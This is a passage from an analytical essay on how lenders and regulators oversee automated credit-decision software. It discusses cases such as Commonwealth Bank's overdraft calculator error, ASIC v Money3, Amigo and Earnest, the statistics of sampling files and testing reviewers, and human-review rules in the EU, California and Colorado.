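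If the allegation about the model is true, the company had a good estimate of its borrowers' difficulties and used it to value the loans, so better prediction would not have protected those borrowers. But the federal duty to check ability to repay covers mortgages and not car loans, and the lawsuit also relied heavily on claims about hidden charges and deception. A victory for the plaintiffs therefore might not establish a general duty to assess affordability.

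No court is known to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. Credit Acceptance Corporation (2023) asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs were still opposing its efforts to get out of it in October 2024. In April 2025 the bureau moved to withdraw and leave the case to New York. That is the latest development listed in Law360's *People of The State of New York v. Credit Acceptance Corporation*, which lists no final judgment or settlement.

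### Is default the best available proxy?

Lenders can still make a reasonable case for predicting default. They all record missed payments in much the same way, at almost no cost, and can later check their predictions against what happened. Hardship is harder for them to see and is partly a matter of judgment. Two households with the same budget may cope very differently, and a lender cannot easily find out which one skipped meals. On this view, default is an imperfect but measurable standard, and a stricter test would mostly turn away people who would have managed.

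The FCA's research gives this argument some support. Before capping the price of payday loans in 2015, the regulator collected data on 99% of the market. It found that borrowers with the lowest credit scores had, on average, a more than 40% chance of paying late or not at all. They were also more likely to default on other debts and exceed their overdraft limits. A low credit score therefore identified people whom these loans were likely to harm. The FCA expected about 11% of borrowers to lose access under the cap and concluded that those who had only just qualified would be better off without the loans. For people with higher scores, the benefits and drawbacks were more closely balanced.

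Refusing a loan can help the applicant, but the FCA did not find that refusal helped everyone, and a test strict enough to refuse people with higher scores could harm them. Its research was also about a price cap, so it does not show whom a particular affordability test would exclude.

Default works less well as a proxy for hardship among people who keep paying. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers, 150 suffer substantial hardship. Of these, 60 default and 90 repay in full. A model that predicted default perfectly would identify only the 60, or 40% of those in hardship. More data and a better algorithm could not improve on that, because the other 90 have the same recorded outcome as borrowers who repaid comfortably.

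Using default to test whether the proxy is adequate makes the problem harder to notice. Sunny cited a 2016 paper in which the FCA said that the data showed no clear detriment from repeat and multiple borrowing. Judge Worster noted that the analysis was based on immediate arrears and did not address debt spirals. Researchers who measure harm by arrears will tend to find little harm among people who borrow to avoid arrears.

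A lender can look for signs of hardship as well as predict default. Before lending, it can calculate whether the repayments fit the borrower's verified budget and count the loans it has already made to that person. Afterwards, it can record signs of hardship in a sample of borrowers who paid on time, such as new high-cost loans, a growing overdraft or unpaid utility bills. The gap between loans would be an obvious measure, because the FCA found in its 2014 research that borrowers took out 52% of payday loans within 14 days of paying off another.

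These signs are imperfect too. Sunny argued that some customers used its loans like an overdraft, sometimes at lower cost, and that taking another loan soon after the last did not prove hardship. That is a good reason to ask the customer about the repeat borrowing, but not to leave the pattern out of the assessment.

A lender that measures both outcomes still has to decide how to combine them. If it averages them into one score, an excellent repayment record can cancel out clear signs of hardship, and applicants like Mr Kuschel will pass. Separate limits avoid this. With $p$ as the estimated chance of default and $q$ as the estimated chance of hardship, the system would approve an application automatically only if

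$$p \le a \quad \text{and} \quad q \le b$$

and would send an applicant with a low $p$ and a high $q$ to a person. The lender can set $a$ according to its prices and its appetite for losses. It should not set $b$ that way, because charging more interest does nothing to make a loan affordable.

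## Supervising the system and answering for its errors

A lender can set sensible limits and still lend badly if its software uses the wrong figures. This happened at Commonwealth Bank from July 2011 to September 2015, when the automated calculator it used to assess certain personal overdraft applications contained a programming error. Customers had declared their housing and living expenses, but for some of them the calculator entered housing costs of $0 and replaced their living expenses with a benchmark that was sometimes much lower.

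According to ASIC's *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), an error led CBA to approve 9,577 customers it would otherwise have declined and to give another 1,152 too high a limit. Some customers got an overdraft even though they had declared expenses greater than their income. After an ASIC surveillance exercise, the bank found the error in an internal review and reported it. It paid $180,000 in penalties and said it would write off about $2.5 million, an average of roughly $233 per affected customer.

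No court examined the error. The bank paid four infringement notices, which ASIC can issue when it has reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken the law, and paying one is not an admission. The later Westpac ruling would also weaken part of ASIC's case, because the judges accepted a calculation that used a benchmark even for borrowers who had declared higher living expenses. But Westpac's system did subtract rent. The appeal judges were also protecting a lender's freedom to choose its method, and nobody at Commonwealth Bank had chosen to assume that tenants paid no rent.

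Wrongful approvals can continue for a long time because customers who got the money they wanted have little reason to complain. If one of them later falls behind, the account looks like any other bad debt. Customers who are wrongly declined may ask why, so a lender that waits for complaints will hear mostly about the errors that lost it business. Peter Kell, then ASIC's deputy chairman, said that with automated decisions "ongoing monitoring is needed to ensure that information is correctly inputted into systems".

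### What a sample of files could have caught

The simplest form of monitoring is to draw some files at random and have a person compare the figures in the calculation with those on the application. If a share $p$ of all files is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ files includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of files that are wrong | 50 files | 150 files | 300 files |
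| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

Commonwealth Bank said the error affected about 11,000 customers, fewer than 2% of its personal overdraft customers. The share of wrong files in a sample of new applications could have been higher, because the bank's overdraft customers presumably included people who had opened their overdrafts before the error began. ASIC's figures also count only the customers for whom the error changed the result. The false zero probably appeared on the files of other customers who could afford the overdraft, where a reviewer could have caught it just as easily.

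The error lasted about 50 months. Even if only 1% of files were wrong, a bank that sampled 150 files a month would have had about a 99% chance of drawing at least one wrong file within three months.

These are the chances that a wrong file is in the sample, and somebody still has to recognise it. If a reviewer notices a wrong file with probability $r$, the chance of catching the error falls to

$$1 - (1-pr)^n$$

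If a reviewer notices only half the wrong files, a 2% error rate is equivalent to 1%, and the chance of catching at least one error in 150 files drops from 95% to 78%. Even 78% is too generous, because the calculation assumes that missing an error in one file doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it in the next. Housing costs of $0, for example, are normal for someone who lives with their parents or owns their home outright. The reviewer needs to see the application form as well as the calculator's output, because a reviewer who sees only the output may accept the zero every time, and then a sample of 10,000 files would be no better than one of 150.

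Random sampling is useful for finding errors that nobody has thought of, but it is a poor way to look for a particular error that somebody has. A short program could instead check every file and flag any where the customer declared rent but the calculator used none.

A lender with only a vague suspicion can sample the files that look suspicious. Suppose that 2% of all files are wrong, and that all of these are among the 20% that show no housing costs. One in ten of the zero-cost files is then wrong, so a random sample of 29 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong file. The lender would need to sample about 150 from all files to have the same chance.

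Test applications with known answers are cheaper still, and a lender can run them before the software goes live. But the Commonwealth Bank error affected only some customers, so a test with one invented tenant might not have revealed it.

### Supervising people: section 47 in Money3

Australian law imposes a duty to supervise, but Parliament wrote it with staff in mind. Section 47 of the credit Act requires a lender to take reasonable steps to ensure that its representatives comply with the credit legislation, and to ensure that they are adequately trained and competent. ASIC accused Money3 of breaching both duties. Justice McElwaine rejected both allegations, even though all four analysts on the disputed loans had failed to use the bank statements to check declared expenses.

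In its closing submissions, ASIC alleged 17 breaches that rested on 81 findings of fact. Many of the findings depended on the report by its expert, Hartman, which the judge had already declined to rely on. ASIC's central allegation was that Money3 trained its analysts to rely on unrealistically low preset living expenses, but it had not proved that the preset amounts were unrealistic.

The more obvious argument was that the training had not worked. Money3's 2017 guide for analysts called bank statements "crucial", but the analysts did not treat them that way. The judge accepted that the failures of all four might, on one view, be evidence of poor training or supervision, and said ASIC could have brought this less complex case. ASIC had not pleaded it, so he did not decide it.

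Money3 also had good evidence of how it trained and supervised its analysts. Ms Costantini, one of the four analysts, testified that new analysts learned the job beside experienced colleagues. For about a month afterwards, a team leader had to approve every assessment before the analyst could tell anyone the result. The analyst could then approve loans of up to $5,000 alone, and later up to $8,000. Team leaders audited each analyst's files roughly once a month. Another of the four had told ASIC that he could not recall such training and that nobody audited his files. However, a company record listed 30 courses he had completed, and the judge gave his account no weight.

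The judge found Ms Costantini careful and honest, but her evidence is a little uncomfortable because she had herself failed to check a borrower's expenses against the bank statements. Money3 evidently did train its analysts and audit their work, yet every analyst on these files left out the same check. Perhaps the auditors shared the analysts' idea of what the job involved. If so, this was the same problem as the calculator's false zero, and auditing more files would not have helped.

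From July 2020 Money3 also audited the staff who settled the loans. Team leaders reprocessed three random files per officer each month. If an officer gets 10% of files wrong, this audit has only a 27% chance of finding an error in a given month, though the chance rises to about 98% over a year. The audit would be more likely to catch a program with the same error rate. With ten officers it covers 30 files a month, and if one program processed them all, all 30 would test that program.

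ASIC raised one software fault under section 47, the "glitch" that put $0.00 into the forms Money3 sent to borrowers. A manager estimated that the repair took "more than a few months", and an analyst thought it took almost a year. ASIC presented this as a failure to train managers to identify and correct compliance problems. The judge could not see how training was relevant, because staff had identified the fault and referred it to the IT department. ASIC also had no evidence that the delay itself was a breach.

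A regulator might do better by challenging the delay itself. It would need evidence of how long such a repair should take and whether the lender could have corrected the forms by hand in the meantime. In *Money3*, ASIC failed to prove that a lender may not leave a known fault in place for a year, but the case does not establish that a lender may do so.

### Is software a representative?

The credit Act defines a lender's representatives as its employees and directors, those of related companies, the credit representatives it has formally appointed, and "any other person acting on behalf of the licensee". In Australian legislation, a "person" can be a human being or a company. A program is neither, so it is not a representative, and the lender's duty under section 47 to train its representatives does not apply to it.

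A company that supplies the program seems to be acting on the lender's behalf if it receives applications, assesses them and returns decisions, but probably not if it sells a licence and leaves the lender to run the program. Neither *Money3* nor *Westpac* decided this.

A lender gains little from the gap, because the rest of section 47 applies to the business and not to the people in it. The lender must do "all things necessary" to ensure that it conducts its credit activities efficiently, honestly and fairly, which sounds stricter than taking reasonable steps. It must comply with the credit legislation, stay competent to lend, and have adequate arrangements and systems for meeting its section 47 duties, documented in a written plan. Lenders that APRA, the Australian prudential regulator, does not supervise must also have adequate technological and human resources and risk management systems.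 Banks must meet APRA's own standards on those subjects.

What counts as adequate depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the lending, so a program that approves thousands of loans a month seems to need stronger controls than a team of ten analysts. The lender must also still train and supervise the people who work with the program, including those who write its rules, review the samples and decide when to turn it off. Under this reading, a lender could breach section 47 by putting someone who does not understand a scoring model in charge of it.

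A 2022 Federal Court case about cybersecurity gives some idea of how a judge might apply these broader duties. RI Advice, a financial advice company, admitted that it had not managed the risk of cyberattacks adequately, in breach of very similar duties in investment law. Justice Rofe said that a company cannot reduce this risk to zero but can reduce it to an acceptable level, and that deciding what is adequate requires technical expertise.

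If the same approach applied to lending software, a regulator that objected to a model's design would need an expert to explain what competent lenders do. ASIC had no such expert in *Money3*. A regulator would be unlikely to need an expert to establish an obvious fact, such as that tenants pay rent.

### Models from outside suppliers

Lenders often buy the model, or the data that goes into it, from another company. Earlier cases show how easily this goes wrong. Credit agencies put Sunny's loans in a category that Sunny's own rule did not count, and illion's expense categories were often unreliable. In both cases, the lender could find the problem just by comparing the supplier's categories with records it already held, without seeing the supplier's code.

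The FCA has warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). In the United States, the mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak recommends asking a supplier what data it trained the model on and how the model produces its result (quoted in Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). Examiners also want to know whether the supplier's subcontractors meet the standards that apply to the bank.

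*Money3* gives some limited support to lenders that rely on outside suppliers. ASIC complained that the company's online training modules were out of date. An outside provider had written them, and Justice McElwaine noted that ASIC had not explained why it was unreasonable for Money3 to rely on that provider. So reliance on a supplier can be reasonable, and the regulator has to show why it was not. But a court would probably expect a lender to check a bought-in model more carefully than a training module, because the model may make the lending decision itself, while the module only informs the person who makes it.

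A lender can do quite a lot to supervise a model without seeing inside it. It can run the model on past loan applications, including files that staff have already checked by hand, and it can require the supplier to announce changes. It needs to know about changes because a sample of last month's decisions doesn't show how a version installed yesterday performs.

### The executive who trusted the supplier

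If a lender is responsible for its software, individual executives may be too. UK law makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a financial firm. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulatory system.

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that Spain's Sabadell group had taken over. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and online, telephone and mobile banking failed. The failures affected 5.2 million customers, according to Financial Planning Today, and some waited more than six months for normal service. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and a fine of £48.65 million.

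The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca as well (*Final Notice*, 2023). It set the penalty at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) describes the case as the first of its kind under the senior managers regime.

Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with its main supplier on the project, and he assured the board that the supplier was ready. The regulator found that before doing so he had "failed to ensure that TSB had itself obtained sufficient assurance", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. The Bank of England added that he had not thought enough about whether the matter needed further investigation before he reassured the board.

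The case was a settlement with a regulator and did not involve lending decisions, so it is only an analogy, though a close one for bought-in models. An executive who tells the board that a supplier's scoring model is sound is in much the same position as Abarca, and the supplier's word is unlikely to be enough. The regulator criticised the steps he took before giving the assurance. An executive who had tested the supplier's claims properly could point to those tests even if the system later failed.

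Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and superannuation funds since March 2025, also uses the phrase "reasonable steps". Senior executives of these companies must take reasonable steps to prevent matters that would likely cause a material breach of certain laws, including the consumer credit Act. Under the legislation, these steps include appropriate governance and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems.

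If the Commonwealth Bank calculator went wrong today, an executive would therefore have to explain the programming mistake, what procedure they had for finding it, and why finding it took four years. The last two would be harder to explain, since any large bank will have bugs. "Inappropriate delegation" could also become important if executives start to treat software like a deputy, though the legislation does not specify whether leaving a decision to a program counts as delegation.

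The Australian regime excludes lenders that APRA does not regulate, such as Money3, whereas the UK regime covers ordinary consumer lenders. The Australian gap is strange, since *Money3* suggests that smaller lenders with vulnerable customers need the incentive at least as much as the banks do.

### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors have published a lot about AI, but almost all of it is guidance rather than binding rules. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, which apply through national supervisors, are the most specific about lending and among the oldest. Under them, lenders that use automated models should understand the models' method, data, assumptions and limitations. They should have procedures for detecting bias and poor input data, and be able to trace how an input led to an output. They should also test the quality of the output regularly, and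 have ways to override the model and escalate difficult cases. Human review of a particular decision depends on those last two controls.

The tests in the European guidelines include back-testing, which means comparing a model's predictions with what happened. It is useful but slow. Back-testing would have revealed the overdraft error only if the wrongly approved customers defaulted unusually often, and only after they had taken on the debt. Checking the inputs could have revealed the error before the first approval.

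For Report 798, *Beware the gap*, published in October 2024, ASIC reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 lenders and other financial firms. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Many relied heavily on outside suppliers for their models, and some of these firms lacked suitable arrangements for managing the risk. The data were from the end of 2023, so the report is a poor guide to how much AI these firms use now. ASIC worried that firms would adopt AI faster than they improved their governance of it, and later evidence from the UK suggests it was right to worry.

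### The UK examples and their critics

The FCA has decided not to write special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that UK regulators consider existing rules sufficient, including those on senior managers, outsourcing and model risk management. A parliamentary committee thought firms needed more help. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could harm consumers.

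The FCA's own inquiry, the Mills Review, came first and left the senior managers regime unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman nevertheless expected the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. A lawyer at another firm, TLT, said that "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which followed on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the FCA publication's three subjects as consumer protection (particularly of vulnerable customers), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to expect closer scrutiny.

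*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reproduced a press alert that described the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that enforcement would follow, after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies. Those warnings are predictions by lawyers whom firms pay for advice on enforcement, and the FCA has not had to prove any of the failings in court.

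David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that AI has exposed a gap in the accountability of senior managers. He has a point, because an executive who risks a personal fine wants to know how much testing is enough, and a list of other firms' good and bad practices does not settle that.

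The difficulty comes partly from the nature of a duty to take reasonable steps, because a regulator that prescribed the exact tests would be replacing the standard with a rule. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly. The FCA published further expectations only a month later, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for firms and technology companies whose systems act on behalf of a customer or firm.

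A regulator could be more precise without prescribing a method. For example, it could expect a lender to show that it would probably discover, within three months, an error affecting 1% of its decisions. A small lender might meet this by sampling 100 files a month, which gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one affected file in three months, provided that its reviewers could recognise the error. A large lender might check every file automatically. Executives would know what to ask for, and the expectation would still apply when the software changed. None of the regulators discussed here has adopted such a target.

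### American examiners and the kill switch

US banking regulators have also mostly relied on their existing approach to models. The idea behind it goes back to 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The two agencies wanted banks to subject each model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, do not depend on its success, and have enough influence to get it changed.

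By June 2026 the two agencies were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report that Sexton summarised. They wanted banks to map where they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending and describe how humans oversee it. They also asked whether the systems could access data they were not supposed to, and whether the bank had a kill switch to shut a system down if something went wrong.

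A kill switch is sensible for a system that can do damage quickly, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the damage. Commonwealth Bank could presumably have stopped using its calculator on any day between 2011 and 2015, but it did not know about the error. A lender that turns off its software also needs another way to assess new applications, or it will be under pressure to turn the software back on.

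Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top banking supervisor, said in April 2026 that regulators should assess whether the current guidance is "fit for the future". In July, she said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). The remarks are compatible, since a bank can choose its own tools and still have to show that they work, but they don't suggest that she wants many new requirements. Other critics told Sexton's publication that any formal guidance might be out of date by the time it appeared.

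Idziak's rule of thumb for AI agents and chatbots was to treat them like human employees and not tolerate from the software what you would not tolerate from a person. This is a sound guide to responsibility and matches what the courts and regulators have said about lenders, but it is less useful as a guide to supervision. Money3 trained its analysts one at a time and gave each of them more authority as they improved. A lender could introduce a program just as gradually, but the program might then repeat one mistake on every file it applies to, which ten separately trained analysts are less likely to do. A lender can also test software in ways an employee would not put up with, such as re-running 50,000 old applications overnight after every change.

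### Amigo and Earnest

Two enforcement cases show what regulators consider inadequate more clearly than the guidance does. Amigo was a British company that lent to people with poor credit if a friend or relative guaranteed the loan. In February 2023 the FCA publicly censured it for failing to check affordability properly between November 2018 and March 2020. The FCA criticised Amigo's heavily automated lending process for not adequately considering the circumstances of borrowers or their guarantors. Nearly one in four guarantors had to make payments.

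The FCA said it would have fined Amigo £72.9 million, but imposed no fine because the company could show that paying would cause it serious financial hardship. No court tested the regulator's finding. The FCA criticised Amigo's process itself, whereas Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator departed from the bank's own rules, so checking it against those rules would have exposed the fault. At Amigo, a reviewer who checked only whether the software had followed its instructions could have passed file after file, so somebody also has to examine the instructions.

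Reviewing individual loan files would not have revealed the fault alleged in the Earnest case. Earnest, a US student lender, used AI models to help decide who could borrow. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts, including that it had not tested its models for unfair effects on different groups. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

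Each of those files could have contained the right college and default rate, and a reviewer checking it against the application form would have found nothing to correct. The alleged problem appears only when someone compares results across groups. A lender that only samples files for mistakes will miss it, however large the sample.

The settlement did not decide whether Earnest had broken the law, but its terms are more concrete than most guidance. Earnest had to set up a written governance system for its models, with fair-lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments, and report regularly to the attorney general on its compliance. A regulator asking a court to order better supervision of software would be more likely to succeed with terms like these than with the vague order ASIC sought against Money3, because they specify the tests the company must run and the official who will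 read the results.

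## Human review of automated decisions

Lenders use sampling and testing to look for faults that affect many loans, whereas in human review a person examines one decision at a time and has the information and authority to change it. Lenders can give people four different jobs around an automated system, but not everyone in these jobs does human review in this sense.

| The person's job | Example | What this person is likely to miss |
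| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every application | Money3's credit analysts | Anything outside their instructions |
| Decide the applications that the software refers | Westpac's credit officers | Mistakes in applications that the software decides itself |
| Review a decision when the applicant asks | A reviewer under Colorado's new law | Loans that the lender should have refused |
| Monitor the system | Staff who sample files or test the software | One borrower's unusual circumstances |

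Review on request suits responsible lending poorly, because the duty protects people from loans they cannot afford, while a right to a reviewer mainly helps people whom the software wrongly turned down. The Commonwealth Bank customers who wrongly got overdrafts, for example, had no refusal to challenge.

### What each law requires

Australian lending law has no general requirement that a person make the lending decision. The majority in *Westpac* accepted automated assessments. The section 47 duty to have adequate compliance systems comes closest to requiring someone to monitor the software.

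The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a special rule for decisions based solely on automated processing. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019) that the regulation has a "clear policy preference for human-in-the-loop systems", in which a person takes part in the decision.

Despite the word "solely", a lender does not necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign a refusal based on a software-generated score. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule can therefore apply to the agency's score even though someone at the lender formally decides.

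Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 adds human intervention and review for consumer credit. It has applied since 20 November 2026, but much national legislation is late, so an applicant's practical position may still depend on the country. Górski notes that the right to an explanation in the same article arises when the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. On that wording, the right applies even if a person makes the final decision.

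The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Górski reads the explanation provisions of Articles 13 and 14 as mainly requiring the supplier to give the lender the tools and knowledge to interpret the system's output. This helps whoever approves applications or monitors the system, but it does not give the borrower someone to review the decision.

The UK's 2025 data law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". California rules that start on 1 January 2027 spell out what such a phrase might require. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If all three conditions are met, the system falls outside California's rules. Otherwise the business must, with some exceptions, offer people either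 a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

Colorado's law starts on the same day and covers more. It can apply to software that only guides or assists a decision, if the output "materially influences" the result, so having a person make the final decision does not automatically exempt the system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary, describes a right to request meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome. Zweifel-Keegan counts materially less favourable terms as an adverse outcome, so a borrower who gets the loan at a much higher price might also be able to request human review.

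### Colorado's account of a meaningful review

Colorado's governor signed the law in May 2026, and it replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's Department of Law has now adopted detailed rules, including on when a company can decline a request for human review.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) is unusually specific about the reviewer's job. The department revised the draft in October after comments from businesses and others, so the adopted wording may differ.

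Under the August draft, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did, whenever feasible. The reviewer needs to understand the subject and what the software considered. Senior managers may not influence the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company has 45 days to finish the review and should suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime if it can. Suspension helps a tenant facing the end of a lease, but it does little for a rejected loan applicant because it does not provide the money.

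The reviewer first works out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the company may be able to fix it and run the decision again. But suppose a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, and the tenant has proof that an investigation cleared them. The software would repeat the mistake if run again because it has no access to that proof, so the reviewer has to read the proof.

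The draft also bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists several kinds of software that the law does not count as such technology, including calculators and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. So a reviewer could presumably use an automatic summary of bank statements, but not a second credit score.

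A summary can mislead a reviewer just as badly, as illion's summary of Consumer 2's spending would have done.

#### How much review a refused borrower gets

Colorado's right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors, including the harm to the consumer, whether it is reversible, what the evidence might add, the size of the company and the cost of the review. These factors are close to the Shirt calculus, but Australian courts use the calculus to decide how much a lender should check before lending, while Colorado's factors determine what a person can demand afterwards.

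The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable if the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and the tenant benefits from this presumption. The draft's example of a refused borrower is a shopper who applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, and the review in that case is much more limited. Once the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's threshold, they do not have to look at the underlying evidence.

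That may be enough for a store card. It would be a poor general model for lending, because it tests only whether the software followed its instructions, and so would have missed the fault at Amigo. The shopper could get more by disputing a particular figure, since the draft requires the company to repeat the decision after correcting wrong data. But people can dispute a figure only if they know the software used it, which is one reason a right to review depends on a right to an explanation.

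It is not clear where an ordinary car loan would fall. A car is not a basic need for everyone, but people can lose their jobs if they lose access to one, and a reviewer could take that into account under the factors.

American lenders have objected to the rules' timetable as well as their content. AFSA (2026), a trade body for consumer lenders, told the department in September that a human review function "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks". It asked the department to wait nine to twelve months after the rules were final before enforcing them. Lenders had known since May that they would need reviewers, but they could hardly train them in standards that the department was still revising. According to the US Chamber of Commerce, the department responded that it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

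### When the reviewer agrees with the software

The Chamber's larger complaint is about the October draft's presumption that a software output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the Chamber that this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software, which reduces businesses' incentive to employ such reviewers.

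The Chamber is right that agreement proves little. Suppose the software and the reviewer each reach the correct answer on 90% of applications, and their mistakes are unrelated. Since each application has only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

They would agree on 82% of applications even if the reviewer never looked at the software's answer.

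But a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and the company has the evidence. It can also use the same arithmetic to test its own staff. In this example, the reviewer should disagree with the software on about 54 of every 300 applications. A reviewer who never disagrees is almost certainly following the software. Even if both were right 99% of the time, the company should expect about six disagreements, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%. The real number of disagreements would be somewhat lower, because the reviewer and the software may make mistakes on the same applications.

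Reversals are also an imperfect sign of meaningful review. The August draft says that a full reversal of the original decision indicates that the review was meaningful, and often it does. But a reviewer could reverse every tenth refusal without opening the file, and a careful reviewer would reverse few decisions if the software was good.

### Two minutes and a score

A lender might employ someone to confirm every decision. This person has full authority to overrule the software, but has two minutes for each application and sees only a credit score and the software's recommendation.

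Two applicants both score 640. The first score is correct. The second is too high because the software left out the applicant's rent. The reviewer's screen looks the same for both, so the reviewer can approve both, refuse both, or choose between them at random. In mathematical terms, the reviewer's decision $d$ depends only on the score $s$:

$$d = g(s)$$

A reviewer needs the application, the bank statements and enough time to read them. A reviewer who sees only the system's output can do no more than apply a rule to it, usually a cut-off, and a computer could do that. Spending twenty minutes on that output instead of two would not improve the review.

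A reviewer who sees only a score would probably not count for much under the laws that address human review. In California, the reviewer fails the requirement to analyse other relevant information, so the system is treated as deciding without human involvement. Under Colorado's October draft, a decision that matched the recommendation would trigger the presumption, and the lender would have no independent review to point to. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a lender that uses such a reviewer is hard to distinguish from one that draws strongly on the score.

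In Australia, the outcome depends on what happened before the application reached the reviewer. If the software had compared the applicant's declared expenses with the bank statements and asked the applicant about any large difference, the lender might have met its section 130 duties without the reviewer adding anything. If neither the software nor another employee had compared them, the reviewer could not do so, because they did not have the statements.

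Giving reviewers access to the file is not enough either. Money3's analysts had the bank statements and the authority to refuse the loan, but understood their job too narrowly to use them. A lender would have to tell its reviewers what to compare, and ideally show them the two figures side by side.

### Whether review reduces errors

The Australian cases give mixed evidence on whether human review helps. Money3's analysts overlooked borrowers' spending, but they had learned to distrust illion's categories. The Commonwealth Bank employee who heard about David Harris's gambling immediately saw why it mattered.

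There are only a handful of these cases, and cases mostly come to court because something has gone wrong, so a lender can't use them to estimate how often its own reviewers will help. It has to count how many wrong decisions its reviewers correct and how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones.

Let $e$ be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

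$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$ec > (1-e)f$$

The table shows the effect of a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones, for two hypothetical groups of applications.

| | All applications | Applications with warning signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before review | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions left uncorrected | 2.5% | 10% |
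| Right decisions that the reviewer spoils | 2.85% | 2.4% |
| Wrong after review | 5.35% | 12.4% |

Across all applications, this reviewer makes the results slightly worse, because so many of the software's decisions are already correct and the reviewer wrongly changes some of them. Among applications with warning signs, the reviewer removes more than a third of the errors. Referral can therefore work better than having a person review every decision, as long as the referral rule selects the decisions that are likely to be wrong. At Westpac, even good credit officers could not help a borrower whose application the bank's rules failed to refer to them.

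The table gives every error equal weight, which a lender should not do. Wrongly approving a loan that leads to somebody losing their home is much worse than wrongly refusing a store card. A lender that mainly wants to prevent unaffordable loans might accept a reviewer who overturns some correct approvals, although the people refused would have good reason to object.

A lender can estimate $c$ and $f$ by adding applications with known answers to the reviewers' normal queue. Some should contain mistakes that software has actually made, such as a missing rent figure, and others should be correct. Reviewers must not be able to tell which applications are tests, or the results will show how they behave when they know they are being tested. If a reviewer never notices a missing rent figure, the lender can find out whether the reviewer lacks the information, the time or the instruction to look for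 it.

### Is a human reviewer necessary?

The Australian rulings do not support a general rule that reasonable steps require a person. *Westpac* did not test the bank's inquiries or verification, but nothing in *Money3* requires a person to carry them out. A lender that used software to ask sensible questions, check the answers and act on any discrepancies would have a good argument that it had done what the Act requires.

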